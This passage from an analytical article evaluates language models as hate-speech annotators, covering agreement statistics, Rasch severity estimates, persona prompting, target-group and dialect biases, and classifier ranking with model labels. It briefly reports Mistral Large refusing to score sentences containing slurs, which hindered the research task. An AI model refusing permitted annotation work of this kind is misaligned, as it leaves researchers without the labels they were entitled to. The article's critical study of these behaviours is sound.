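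Using Fleiss's kappa in the denominator would mean taking the square root of a negative number on both English datasets. On DETESTS, where Fleiss's kappa is 0.045, normalized cross-kappa would rise from 0.357 to 0.74. Piot and colleagues didn't miscalculate, since they followed Wong and colleagues in using Cohen's kappa. But such a large difference between the two kappas is a sign that the models aren't interchangeable.

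Each of the three columns of human labels in HateXplain, such as "Human 1", combines labels from many workers, so agreement should be similar for every pair of columns. Llama, Nemo and DeepSeek, by contrast, are each a single fixed system. Llama and DeepSeek, which are closely related, have a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but Nemo's kappas with them are 0.09 and 0.04, so the average of 0.244 doesn't describe any of the pairs.

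Other work suggests that such differences between models are stable. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models grading the safety of answers were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with one another. More raters can average out noise, but adding models changes the makeup of the group, and these three do not represent any obvious population of models.

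### Human agreement as the only yardstick

To normalize comparisons between crowd workers and experts, Wong and colleagues also suggest dividing by the experts' reliability alone. When people are treated as the experts, the models score 0.18, 0.28 and 0.24 on the three datasets, while another group of similar people would score 1. Disagreement among the models no longer raises these scores, but they still combine Nemo with two models that hardly match people at all. Nemo alone would score about 0.61 on HateXplain, 0.56 on Measuring Hate Speech and 0.37 on DETESTS.

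*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using scores from five models and three people on the same items. On two subjective criteria, agreement between models and people was 58% and 66% as high as agreement among people. On answer quality, which is more verifiable, it was 88% as high. The models appeared better than people on answer quality when they were compared with the average of the three people, while the people were compared only with each other. This advantage disappeared when both were compared in the same way.

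*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives the strongest evidence in the models' favour. It repeats 14 annotation studies from the social sciences. In the seven studies where people agreed more with each other, their average reliability was 0.61, and agreement between models and people was between 0.47 and 0.64 for every model except Mistral 7B. In the other seven, people's average reliability was only 0.28, and the same models' agreement with people was between 0.29 and 0.44. Low agreement with a model may therefore just mean that people disagree on the task.

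The higher figures for models don't imply that models understand people better than people do. If 60% of people consider a post hateful, two people chosen at random agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the more popular answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time, but it never gives the answer that the other 40% would.

The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, assesses whether a model is a better option than recruiting another person. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that a study applied the test to six models and, on nine of ten datasets, found at least one that could replace human annotators. The same model need not have passed on all nine, so a research team would still have to find the right one for its own data.

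Models can also agree with each other but not with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did when scoring legal reasoning. The highest rank correlation between a model's scores and the human scores was only 0.33, for GPT-5.5.

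### Predicting how divided people will be

A model could allow for disagreement more directly by predicting it. For the hostel-and-bikes post, a useful answer might be that about half of readers would call it hateful. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 10,753 tweets that five trained annotators had labelled offensive or not. All five annotators agreed on 4,535 tweets, four agreed on 3,156, and they split three to two on the remaining 3,062.

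GPT-4o matched the majority on 94% of the unanimous tweets, 81% of the four-to-one tweets and 60% of the three-to-two tweets. One of the five annotators, picked at random, would match the majority on 100%, 80% and 60%. GPT-4o therefore does about as well as a person on the contested tweets, even though the comparison slightly favours the person, whose own vote helped form the majority. Lu, Ma and colleagues see the decline in GPT-4o's accuracy as a failure to resolve subjective cases, but it could hardly do much better on the contested tweets unless it could predict the votes of particular people.

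The evidence on confidence is more damaging. Lu, Ma and colleagues measured confidence by asking each model for a label at five randomness settings and averaging the answers. Ideally, a model would switch between answers on tweets that split annotators three to two, but most models gave the same answer nearly every time, with agreement between runs (kappa) above 0.75. GPT-4o's mean squared error in predicting the share of "offensive" votes rose from 0.05 on unanimous tweets to 0.19 on three-to-two tweets, where always predicting 50% would have given an error of 0.01. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made GPT-4o more accurate overall, but its error on the three-to-two tweets rose with all seven combinations of examples.

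They also report that the correlation between confidence and human votes fell from 0.81 to 0.23 for GPT-4o. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems because the share of "offensive" votes takes only two values within each group of tweets, such as 40% and 60%. The correlation therefore mostly measures how often the model chose the majority label.

Repeated sampling may also be a poor way to measure how well a model can predict disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared it with asking the model what proportion of annotators would say yes. Across 120 matched comparisons on hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers, asking directly predicted disagreement better more than 90% of the time. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label, so a method that improves ordinary accuracy can make predictions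 of disagreement worse.

One measure was the correlation between predicted and actual variance in people's labels. Variance is highest when people split evenly and zero when they all agree. On 1,000 random posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, the best prompted model reached a correlation of 0.46. DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained on thousands of posts with several human labels each, reached 0.55. Large models therefore pick up some signs of controversy, but a small one can do better if researchers have already paid for the labels to train it.

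Ni and colleagues also tested 200 posts on which at least a third of the annotators were in the minority. The best prompted model's predictions of the share of people who would say "hate" were off by 0.17 on average. Predicting 0.5 for every post would have been off by at most 0.167, because the true share was always between one third and two thirds. The models were not told that all the posts were contested, but they would need to identify contested posts in order to pass them to people.

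On contested items across all datasets, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary models in 82% of matched comparisons. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step usually helped. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where the two kinds of model differed, and in 85% the reasoning model answered as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. The gap was small on contested hate speech, though. Without examples in the prompt, the average error was 0.222 for reasoning models, 0.207 for ordinary models reasoning step by step and 0.233 for ordinary models answering directly. The tests covered models of the DeepSeek-R1 generation, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

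Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, tried to train two 8B models to match their confidence to human disagreement. They first taught each model to give a label, an explanation that mentions possible reasons for disagreement, and a confidence score. They then rewarded it for good explanations and for confidence that matched the human vote. They tested the models partly on the same offensive tweets as *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*.

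Before training, Llama 3.1 8B's predictions of the share of "offensive" votes were off by an average of 0.316, and Qwen 3 8B's by 0.269. Calculated from the test tweets' vote counts, the error from guessing a share of one in five for every tweet is 0.290. Llama did worse than this fixed guess, and Qwen only slightly better. Training reduced the error to 0.169 for Llama and 0.160 for Qwen.

The correlation with human votes also rose, from 0.50 to 0.72 for Llama. Some of that increase comes from choosing the right label more often, since the measure depends on the model's choice of label as well as its confidence. Training Llama on majority labels alone raised the correlation to 0.62. The full method also needed several human votes on each of thousands of training tweets, and it transferred poorly to new tasks. After training on sarcasm, Qwen's error on the offensive tweets was 0.228, lower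 than with no training but well above 0.160.

### Models that play a member of a group

A predicted 50–50 split still doesn't show who is on which side. In the Brexit tweets described earlier, Muslim immigrants sometimes saw hate where the control group saw none. Researchers have therefore tried giving models a persona, an instruction to answer as someone of a particular age, gender or background. In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) examine this kind of demographic perspective-taking in hate speech annotation.

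*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tested three models and found that personas improved their hate speech labels but made their explanations worse. The labels given under each persona did not match those of the real group it was meant to represent. Labels from different personas also agreed closely with each other, and the models flagged too much content with or without a persona. A persona prompt can therefore improve labels overall without reproducing the differences between groups.

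According to *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), persona prompts often fail for the groups they are supposed to represent. The paper proposes collecting more human labels from the groups where the model does worst and using them to correct the model's estimates. People in those groups then have to do more of the annotation, and the method still uses age, gender and education as rough proxies for how someone reads a text.

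*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) makes a case for models by having them predict a group's average opinion. In one of its experiments, non-binary participants rated the toxicity of comments from a pool of 120, and the share who called a comment toxic became the correct answer. In separate annotations, people estimated that share, and models did the same with identical definitions and response format. People find this difficult too, so a model could do it better than they can without being able to stand in for any particular member of the group. The experiment still needed ratings from non-binary people to establish which estimates were right.

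## Where model labels differ systematically: strictness, target group, dialect and wording

Two people can rank a set of posts in the same order, from friendly to vicious, and still label many of them differently because one has a lower threshold for calling a post "hate". Exam marking has the same problem, since a harsh examiner gives an essay a lower mark than a generous one does. A Rasch model estimates the quality of the essays and the harshness of the examiners together from the marks. Kennedy and colleagues built the Measuring Hate Speech dataset around such a model, with comments in place of essays. In August 2026, Pratik Sachdeva and Nathan Boudol used it in *Rating the Raters* to place language models on the same scale as the human annotators.

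### Separating the rater from the comment

Most of the dataset's ten questions have five possible answers. The many-facet Rasch model describes each step from one answer to the next more hateful one, for instance from "agree" to "strongly agree" that a comment is insulting. If p(k) is the probability of the more hateful answer and p(k−1) that of the answer just below it, then

log [p(k) / p(k−1)] = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

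Here θ is the comment's hatefulness score, and δ is the difficulty of the question, which is high for the question about genocide because few comments get a yes. The rater's severity is α. Severe raters have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful, so raters with low severity flag the most comments. The last term, τ(k), is the threshold for step k, which should be higher for "strongly agree" than for "agree".

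Suppose the hostel-and-bikes post has a score of 0.5, and the question "is this hate speech?" has a difficulty of 0.8. The only answers are yes and no, so there is a single step, and its threshold is 0 by convention. The three models' severities below are published values, and the other numbers are invented.

| Rater | Severity | Log-odds of "yes" | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person with severity 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.74 | 43% |
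| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | −0.12 | 0.89 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 0.19 | 1.21 | 55% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 0.46 | 1.58 | 61% |

For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the sum is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.76 = 0.46, so the most likely label for the same post changes from "not hate" to "hate". Severity shifts every comment by the same amount, so it affects how many comments a rater flags but not how the rater would rank them. If models differed from people only in severity, researchers could estimate it once and subtract it. Much of the study tests whether one number per model is enough.

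### Models start flagging earlier than people

Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which were among the strongest in spring 2026, and the much older Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered all ten questions about 70 reference comments, each of which had been rated by more than 200 people. The prompt included a definition of hate speech, and models that could reason before answering did so. The researchers fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values they had estimated from human ratings, and fitted only the models' severities and thresholds.

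All nine models had lower severity than the median person, meaning that they flagged text as hate speech more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to the median person, and Llama 3.3 70B, with a severity below −1, was furthest away. Half of all people are also below the median, so GPT-5.4 would probably pass for an ordinary annotator who flags a little early, but it would be odd for nine people all to fall on the same side of it. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) had already reported excessive sensitivity to implicit hate speech in Llama 2 7B, Mixtral and GPT-3.5.

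More capable models tended to flag less. Across 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. Capability therefore accounts for about 27% of the variation in severity, and models from the same company could still differ widely. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest three reasons for the correlation: changes in how companies train their models, the spread of reasoning models, or better judgement of nuance. The data can't separate these explanations, because the more capable models also tend to be newer. The sample is also less varied than it looks, since 25 of the 33 models come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and models from one company probably share training data and methods.

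Despite the difference in severity, models and people order comments similarly. In a separate analysis, a scale built only from the nine models' ratings of 5,990 comments had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human scale. This is high, given that many of the human scores are noisy because they rest on only a few raters each. However, the figure describes the nine models combined, and the comments range from supportive remarks to calls for mass murder. Those extremes are easy to order, so a high correlation across the full range doesn't guarantee good ordering among the borderline comments, where people disagree.

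### The question changes the answer

A model's severity also depends on the question. Sachdeva and Boudol added a correction for each of the 90 combinations of model and question and found 30 statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about nine at the loosest level marked in the study (p < 0.1). For all nine models, the correction on the overall hate speech question is towards flagging even more readily than the model's general severity predicts. Most of the corrections on dehumanization, violence and genocide are in the opposite direction.

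One comment in the dataset swears at an immigrant and tells them to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanizing, but only two of the nine models did. Another comment describes violence against disabled people. Similar shares of people and models called it violent, but 75% of people also called it genocidal, compared with one of the nine models. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that models read the severe questions literally but apply the general label "hate speech" broadly, to almost any comment that has negative language near a group's name. They suspect this comes from safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful output, but they didn't test this.

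This matters for the rest of the field because most studies use only the general question. The models agreed least with the median human answer on that question, with an average weighted kappa of 0.70, against 0.92 for the question about respect. But they agreed with each other on it more than people did (α = 0.86, against 0.66), so a researcher who ran several models could easily mistake a shared tendency for accuracy.

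Models can agree with each other even when they use an answer scale inconsistently. On dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds between the five answers were out of order, so "strongly agree" didn't reliably indicate more than "agree". The models still agreed well about violence, with an alpha of 0.76. Human raters had also used the five answers on genocide inconsistently, so the dataset's creators had already reduced them to two.

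Reversing the order of the questions made most of the nine models more severe, meaning less likely to choose the more hateful answers. The change was significant only for the four least capable models: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. GPT-OSS 120B is usually among the models most likely to flag content as hateful, but reversing the order lowered its odds of giving the more hateful of two neighbouring answers by a factor of 1.84. Its severity rose by log 1.84 = 0.61, from −0.76 to about −0.15, which is slightly above the usual severity of GPT-5.4, one of the models least likely to flag content.

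The reversal was only partial, since the questions about attacking or defending a group and about hate speech stayed at the end. The reversed version dropped an example from the question about dehumanization. Asking one question at a time also had a large effect on at least one model. MiniMax M2.5's severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03, which multiplies its odds of a more hateful answer by almost 1.9. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at −0.49.

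Other evidence suggests that wording matters little. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave four models 1,000 potentially harmful sentences with ten prompts, ten times each. The prompts varied in length, in their definition of hate speech and in the meaning of the scale. Each model was extremely consistent across prompts, with an alpha above 0.9, but the models differed substantially from each other. The sentences were simple and mostly blunt, of the form "All [group] are criminals", so changing the definition would rarely change the label. On the real Bangla comments that Hasan and colleagues used, some models' labels depended heavily on the prompt. The effect of a prompt probably depends on how close the texts are to the model's decision boundary, so a stability check should use the same kind of posts as the study.

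### Small models that miss hate instead

The models that Piot and colleagues tested seem to contradict these findings. Their error counts on HateXplain show that Nemo flags far more posts than people do, but Llama 3.1 8B and the 8B DeepSeek model miss nearly half of the hateful posts and raise few false alarms. The link between capability and severity makes the conflict worse, because if weaker models flag more readily, these two small models should have flagged many posts, as Llama 3.3 70B did on the Rasch scale.

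The prompts seem a better explanation than the datasets. Piot and colleagues counted merely offensive posts in their dataset as not hate, which should have given the models more chances to wrongly flag posts as hate. Sachdeva and Boudol's prompt first asks which groups a comment is about, then poses nine questions on topics such as insult and violence, and only then asks about hate speech, with a definition. By that point the model has already answered questions about targets and hostility. Piot and colleagues asked once, without a definition, and allowed only the word "True" or "False". If a model tends to answer "False" whatever the question, it will miss hate in this format. The 4-bit versions may also behave differently from the full models.

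The labels themselves could also explain the difference, since the error counts for Llama and DeepSeek don't match their published kappas. Running Llama 3.1 8B on the 70 reference comments with both prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the question. Until someone does this, it is fair to say that large models flag too much when answering a detailed questionnaire, but not that every model does so with every prompt.

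### Errors that depend on the target

Differences in a model's errors between groups are harder to justify and correct than a tendency to flag too much or too little for all groups. Piot and colleagues took the majority vote of their three models on HateXplain and broke down its errors by the group each post was about. The table shows nine of their 24 categories.

| Target | Missed hateful posts | Out of | Share |
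|---|---|---|---|
| Asexual people | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Nonreligious people | 48 | 87 | 55% |
| "Minority" | 96 | 188 | 51% |
| Jewish people | 904 | 2,540 | 36% |
| African people | 1,337 | 4,468 | 30% |
| Arab people | 442 | 1,784 | 25% |
| Islam | 648 | 3,195 | 20% |
| Women | 439 | 3,922 | 11% |
| Caucasian people | 152 | 1,698 | 9% |

They concluded that models detect sexism effectively but overlook hate against other minorities. Some of the categories are too small to support any conclusion. Five misses out of five are consistent with a true miss rate from about 48% to 100%. The category for bisexual people contains eight posts, and the one for Buddhism contains ten.

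The larger categories have a different problem, which is that the table's "out of" column probably counts all posts about a group, hateful or not. The three models together missed 2,819 of the 5,930 hateful posts, or 48%. If the table gave the share of hateful posts missed for each group, those shares would average near 48%, but only the first three categories are above it, and they are tiny. The column also adds up to 29,782 over the 24 categories, which would be five groups per hateful post but a more plausible one and a half per post in the whole dataset.

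If so, the shares depend both on how often the models miss hate and on how many of the posts about each group are hateful. Suppose that 20% of the posts about women and 70% of those about Jewish people are labelled "hate". The models would then have missed 439 of 784 hateful posts about women, or 56%, and 904 of 1,778 about Jewish people, or 51%. The 20% and 70% are invented, but they show that the published order of the groups could reverse. HateXplain is public, so the correct shares would be easy to calculate.

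The Rasch study gives firmer evidence because it compares comments with equal hatefulness scores. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated a correction for each pairing of the nine models with the 14 target groups, again relative to the model's general severity, and 82 of the 126 corrections were significant. Every model was more likely to flag comments about Muslims than its general severity would predict, and most were also more likely to flag comments about Jewish people. They were generally less likely to flag comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were mostly less likely to flag than their general severity would predict, while the less capable ones were mostly more likely to. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the largest number of significant corrections.

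With almost 6,000 comments, even small differences can be statistically significant, so the number 82 is a poor guide to their size. A model with a higher bar for one group can still rate comments about that group at least as severely as people do. For example, GPT-5.4's general severity of −0.18 raises its odds of a more hateful answer by a factor of 1.2. A correction that lowered those odds by the same factor for comments about gay people would bring its severity for those comments back to roughly zero.

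All these corrections use human ratings as the zero point, but those ratings also depend on who is rating and who is the target. Muslim immigrants and the control group, for example, rated the Brexit tweets differently. Models that readily flag comments about Muslims may be flagging too many, or their labels may be closer than the crowd workers' to how Muslims read those comments. The Rasch scale can't distinguish between the two because it treats the crowd's average as correct.

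*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) measures bias by comparing groups of annotators, without treating either group's labels as correct. It uses the 135,556 labels in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset and its annotators' self-reported traits, including age, gender, race, religion, politics and income. For each trait, it compares how people with and without it labelled the same posts, often only posts about one target. Suppose two such groups give different labels to 30 of 100 posts, and the first group chooses the more hateful label on 20 of the 30. The bias has a prevalence of 30/100 = 0.30 and an intensity of (20 − 10)/30 = 0.33. An intensity of 1 means that every disagreement goes the same way, even if there are only three, so each number is hard to interpret without the other.

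Giorgi and colleagues found widespread biases among human annotators, which varied considerably in intensity and prevalence. Earlier studies they cite found that younger annotators and those from minorities were more likely to label content as hate speech. A majority label already reflects a mix of these tendencies, which depends on who signed up to annotate. Switching to a model replaces that mix with another, so the useful question is whether the new one is worse for the groups concerned.

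### Seven systems and the same sentences

A platform or researcher who chooses a model also chooses its particular mixture. To find out how much that choice matters, Fasching and Lelkes generated 958,500 hateful sentences from templates, combining "all" or "some" with 125 groups, 55 hateful phrases and an optional call to action. They also added several hundred thousand positive and neutral sentences. When two sentences differ only in the group they name, any difference in a system's scores must come from the name.

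They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective API, an older tool for scoring toxic comments. These versions date from 2024, so the individual results are weak evidence about today's systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation between systems was above 0.2.

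Some of this is only a difference in units. Mistral's and OpenAI's services return their confidence that a text breaks the rules, while the general models rated hatefulness from 1 to 10. Each system also converts scores into decisions in its own way. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.629, so a score of 0.5 would lead to a flag from one and not from the other. A difference in units can't explain why the order of the systems changes with the group, however:

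| System | Hateful sentences about "woke people" | Hateful sentences about Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's service gave the lowest score of the six to one set of sentences and the second highest to the other. That may be deliberate, because most definitions of hate speech treat religion as a protected characteristic but not being "woke". Across all the systems, average scores were also higher for sentences about sexual orientation (0.82), race (0.79) and gender (0.77) than about education (0.56) or interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.50). Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech in terms of protected characteristics, so a system that treated all groups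 the same would be wrong by their definition.

The systems gave some positive sentences very different scores. For sentences such as "All [slur] are great people" with slurs for Black people, Claude's average scores were between 0.86 and 1.00 and those of OpenAI's service between 0.02 and 0.14. For praise of Ku Klux Klan members, Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99, and OpenAI's gave 0.03. People might well disagree about these sentences too, since some would object to the slur in any context and some would consider praise of the Klan an attack on the people it terrorized. The systems' scores in effect amount to opposite answers to these questions, and the answers are mostly undocumented.

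The general models also applied different cut-offs to different groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence with the most severe slur for Black people, however low the score they gave it. Mistral Large's cut-off was about 0.4 for sentences about Christians, 0.5 for sentences about Asians and more than 0.6 for sentences with a slur for Black people. Its results are less reliable than the other models' because it often refused to score sentences with slurs.

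The study had no human labels, so it measures how inconsistent the systems are but cannot show which is right. Both researchers work at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, which says they have been extending the study with a comparison to human perceptions of hate speech.

### African-American English

Labels can depend on who wrote a post as well as whom it is about, and dialect is often a clue to the writer's identity. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 to label seven hate speech datasets and trained a classifier on the labels for each. They then ran the classifiers on tweets in Standard American English and in African-American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak.

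The classifiers gave labels such as hate, offensive or abuse to tweets in African-American English more often than to tweets in Standard American English. They also wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless tweets in African-American English (a higher false positive rate), so differences in content alone don't explain the gap. A moderation system built on these classifiers would remove more harmless posts by Black users while appearing race-neutral.

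Human labels have led to the same result. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that signs of African-American English were correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were written in African-American English or by people who identified themselves as African American. So Okpala and Cheng's finding alone is not a reason to return to human annotators. The two studies together don't show which kind of label produces the larger gap. If the false positives were counted against ordinary human labels, the measured gap could be too small, because a classifier that repeated the annotators' mistake of marking a harmless tweet as offensive would have been counted as correct.

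People and models differed most clearly when they were told a tweet's dialect. When Sap and colleagues told human annotators that a tweet was in African-American English, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. When Okpala and Cheng put the dialect into the prompt, a larger share of tweets in African-American English ended up in the negative categories. People seem to have used the information to reinterpret words that sounded rude to them. For a model, it may only have added the name of a racial group to a text with strong language, a combination that Sachdeva and Boudol suspect triggers the hate speech label. Nobody has tested that link, but the result suggests that instructions that help human annotators may not help models.

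### Safety training and political personas

In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026), heavily safety-trained models were more accurate than "uncensored" ones, which have minimal safety training, scoring 69.0% against 64.1% on a strict measure. The comparison tested whether uncensored models might be more neutral annotators, since safety training could make models quick to flag. All the models failed on irony, performed unevenly across target groups and were too confident, so their stated confidence did not help identify errors.

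In the September 2025 version of their paper, Selvaganapathy and Nasim reported 78.7% for the safety-trained models, a lead of almost 15 points. In the later version, they reduced the lead to five points. They also became more careful about the cause. Because the two kinds of model differ in more than safety training, they now attribute the lead to the models as companies and developers release them, not to safety training by itself. Removing the safeguards still didn't produce a better or more objective annotator.

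The uncensored models changed their answers considerably when asked to label posts in the role of people with particular political views, while the safety-trained models changed theirs less. This resistance helps researchers who want stable labels, but it hinders those who want to simulate a politically mixed panel, since the simulated members will mostly give the same answers.

Personas can still affect a model's labels. The University of Queensland (2026) describes an experiment by Gianluca Demartini's team, which started from a database of 200,000 invented personas, gave each a political orientation test, and had models play 400 of the more extreme ones. The personas hardly affected overall accuracy but changed precision and recall according to their politics. For example, if a persona leads a model to catch 20 more hateful posts and wrongly flag 20 more harmless ones, accuracy stays the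 same but the model flags 40 more posts.

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), which appears to describe the same research, also looked at hate speech against political groups. With Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, left-wing and right-wing personas were each more sensitive to attacks on their own side. Personas with similar politics also agreed with each other more in larger models. Larger models may therefore imitate partisans more convincingly, which makes an unnoticed political cue in a prompt a bigger problem.

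Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four open models personas based on the Myers-Briggs personality types, and the models' labels on three hate speech datasets varied substantially with the persona. They also surveyed human annotators and found that the same traits influenced people's labels.

Giorgi and colleagues tested whether personas have the same biases as the people they imitate, using the traits in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset with Llama 3 8B and three other small open models. The personas were biased, but their biases differed significantly from those of the human annotators with the same traits. If the biases had matched, researchers could have used models to study or balance human biases.

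## Experiments that rank systems by model labels

A model that flags posts too readily, or treats some target groups differently from others, mislabels many individual posts. In their second experiment, Piot and colleagues tested whether such a model's labels can still rank classifiers correctly. They made artificial classifiers for this test from the human labels.

### Classifiers made by flipping labels

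The procedure starts with a copy of the human majority labels, which serves as a perfect classifier with an F1 of 1. The researchers made worse classifiers by flipping the labels of a random share of posts, from "hate" to "not hate" or the reverse. Flipping 20% of HateXplain's 20,109 posts, for example, produces about 1,186 misses among the 5,930 hateful posts and about 2,836 false alarms among the other 14,179. This classifier has a recall of 0.80, a precision of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.70. Flipping more posts makes a worse classifier, so the true ranking is known.

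The researchers then scored every classifier against the human majority labels and again against a language model's labels. They ranked the classifiers by each set of F1 scores and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. They repeated this with the majority vote of the three models and with each person's own labels. The table gives tau, with the average F1 gap in brackets. The gap is positive when the human majority labels gave the higher scores.

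| Labels used for scoring | DETESTS | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemo | 0.952 (0.041) | 0.964 (−0.074) | 0.949 (−0.006) |
| Llama | 0.931 (0.357) | 0.846 (0.338) | 0.788 (0.351) |
| DeepSeek | 0.893 (0.342) | 0.419 (0.370) | −0.747 (0.351) |
| Majority of the three models | 0.910 (0.353) | 0.825 (0.348) | 0.743 (0.347) |
| Least accurate person | 0.997 (−0.020) | 0.998 (0.011) | 0.995 (0.005) |

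The share of classifier pairs ranked in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2. That share was 2–3% for Nemo and 3–11% for Llama. For DeepSeek, it was 5% on DETESTS, 29% on HateXplain and 87% on Measuring Hate Speech, where its ranking was nearly reversed. Combining the models by majority vote did worse than using Llama alone on all three datasets.

Piot and colleagues concluded that carefully selected models can help to compare classifiers when human labels are scarce, provided that someone first checks the correlation on the same dataset. That condition is demanding because the check needs human labels. On the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, Llama and DeepSeek both agreed with people only at about chance level, but one ranked the classifiers fairly well and the other ranked them in almost the reverse order. A researcher with no human labels could not have told which was which.

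The near-perfect results for people are slightly too high because each person's vote counts towards the majority. On HateXplain, all three people agreed on 69% of the posts and split two to one on the rest, so on average a person matches the majority on 69% + ⅔ × 31%, or about 90%. A fairer test would make the classifiers from two people's labels and score them with the third person's. The researchers made this kind of comparison in their first experiment but not in this one. People would probably still rank the classifiers very well, since they agree with each other much more than Nemo agrees with them.

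### Small average gaps that hide large errors

Nemo's F1 gaps are so close to zero that Piot and colleagues describe the distortion as minimal. They call the figure a mean absolute difference, but some of the values are negative, so it must be an ordinary average, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. The next table shows how this cancelling can happen on HateXplain. Its scores are calculated from the published kappas, assuming that Nemo flags 62% of posts and Llama 7.5%, the rates that fit the agreement figures discussed earlier.

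| Share of labels flipped | F1 against human majority | F1 against Nemo | F1 against Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.606 | 0.145 |
| 20% | 0.702 | 0.582 | 0.138 |
| 50% | 0.371 | 0.554 | 0.130 |
| 80% | 0.129 | 0.531 | 0.126 |

All three columns are in the same order, so each gives a tau of 1 here. But Nemo's score for a perfect classifier is 0.39 too low, and its score for one that is wrong on 80% of posts is 0.40 too high. These errors nearly cancel out when averaged over the whole range. However often Nemo flags posts, its kappas are too low for a perfect classifier to get an F1 above about 0.64 on any of the three datasets. Anyone who used Nemo to decide whether a classifier was good enough to deploy would badly misjudge it.

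Llama's scores are all close to 0.13, which is why its average gap is so large. The scores of a perfect classifier and a very poor one differ by only 0.02. With thousands of posts and purely random flips, this difference is enough to recover most of the ranking, but even a small additional influence on the scores could disrupt it.

The paper doesn't give the flip rates, although they largely determine how hard the test was. Some details of the setup can be inferred from the results. One person's tau on HateXplain is 0.999, and with 52 or fewer classifiers a single swapped pair would lower it to 0.998 or less, so there must have been at least 53 classifiers, unless the published figures are averages over several runs. If the flip rates rose evenly from zero, the F1 gaps on HateXplain are consistent with a maximum rate of about 85%.

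In that case, about two in five of the artificial classifiers would have been wrong more often than right. People can tell a classifier with 10% errors from one with 70% without a language model, but each such pair counts towards tau as much as a pair with similar error rates. A test limited to flip rates between 5% and 20% would be more realistic and would probably give worse results.

The F1 gaps also help resolve the conflict between the published kappas and the error counts. If the error counts were right, a perfect classifier would have an F1 of 0.64 against Llama's labels, a gap of 0.36, and the gap would shrink as more labels were flipped. Llama's average gap of 0.338 would then require nearly all the classifiers to have error rates of only about 3%. But at that rate, Nemo's gap would be nearly 0.4, not −0.074. The labels implied by the kappas fit both models' gaps, so the ranking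 experiment almost certainly used the same labels as the kappas, and the error counts don't match either result. Something may still have gone wrong when the researchers collected those labels, but the poor agreement and good ranking were at least measured on the same set.

### What random errors cannot test

All the artificial classifiers make the same kind of error. Real classifiers differ in how readily they flag posts, and they tend to misclassify certain kinds, such as irony or replies that make no sense without the thread. A judge may mislabel the same posts, which is a more serious problem than random mistakes.

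Differences in how often classifiers flag posts are enough on their own to make model labels rank them wrongly. A program that labels every post "hate" has an F1 of 0.46 against HateXplain's human majority labels. Against Nemo's labels, its F1 is 0.77, because Nemo flags 62% of posts. A perfect classifier would get only 0.61 against the same labels. Nemo's labels can therefore have a tau of 0.96 in the flipping experiment and still rank this program above a perfect classifier. Random flipping can't expose this weakness, because it ties a classifier's flagging rate to its overall error rate.

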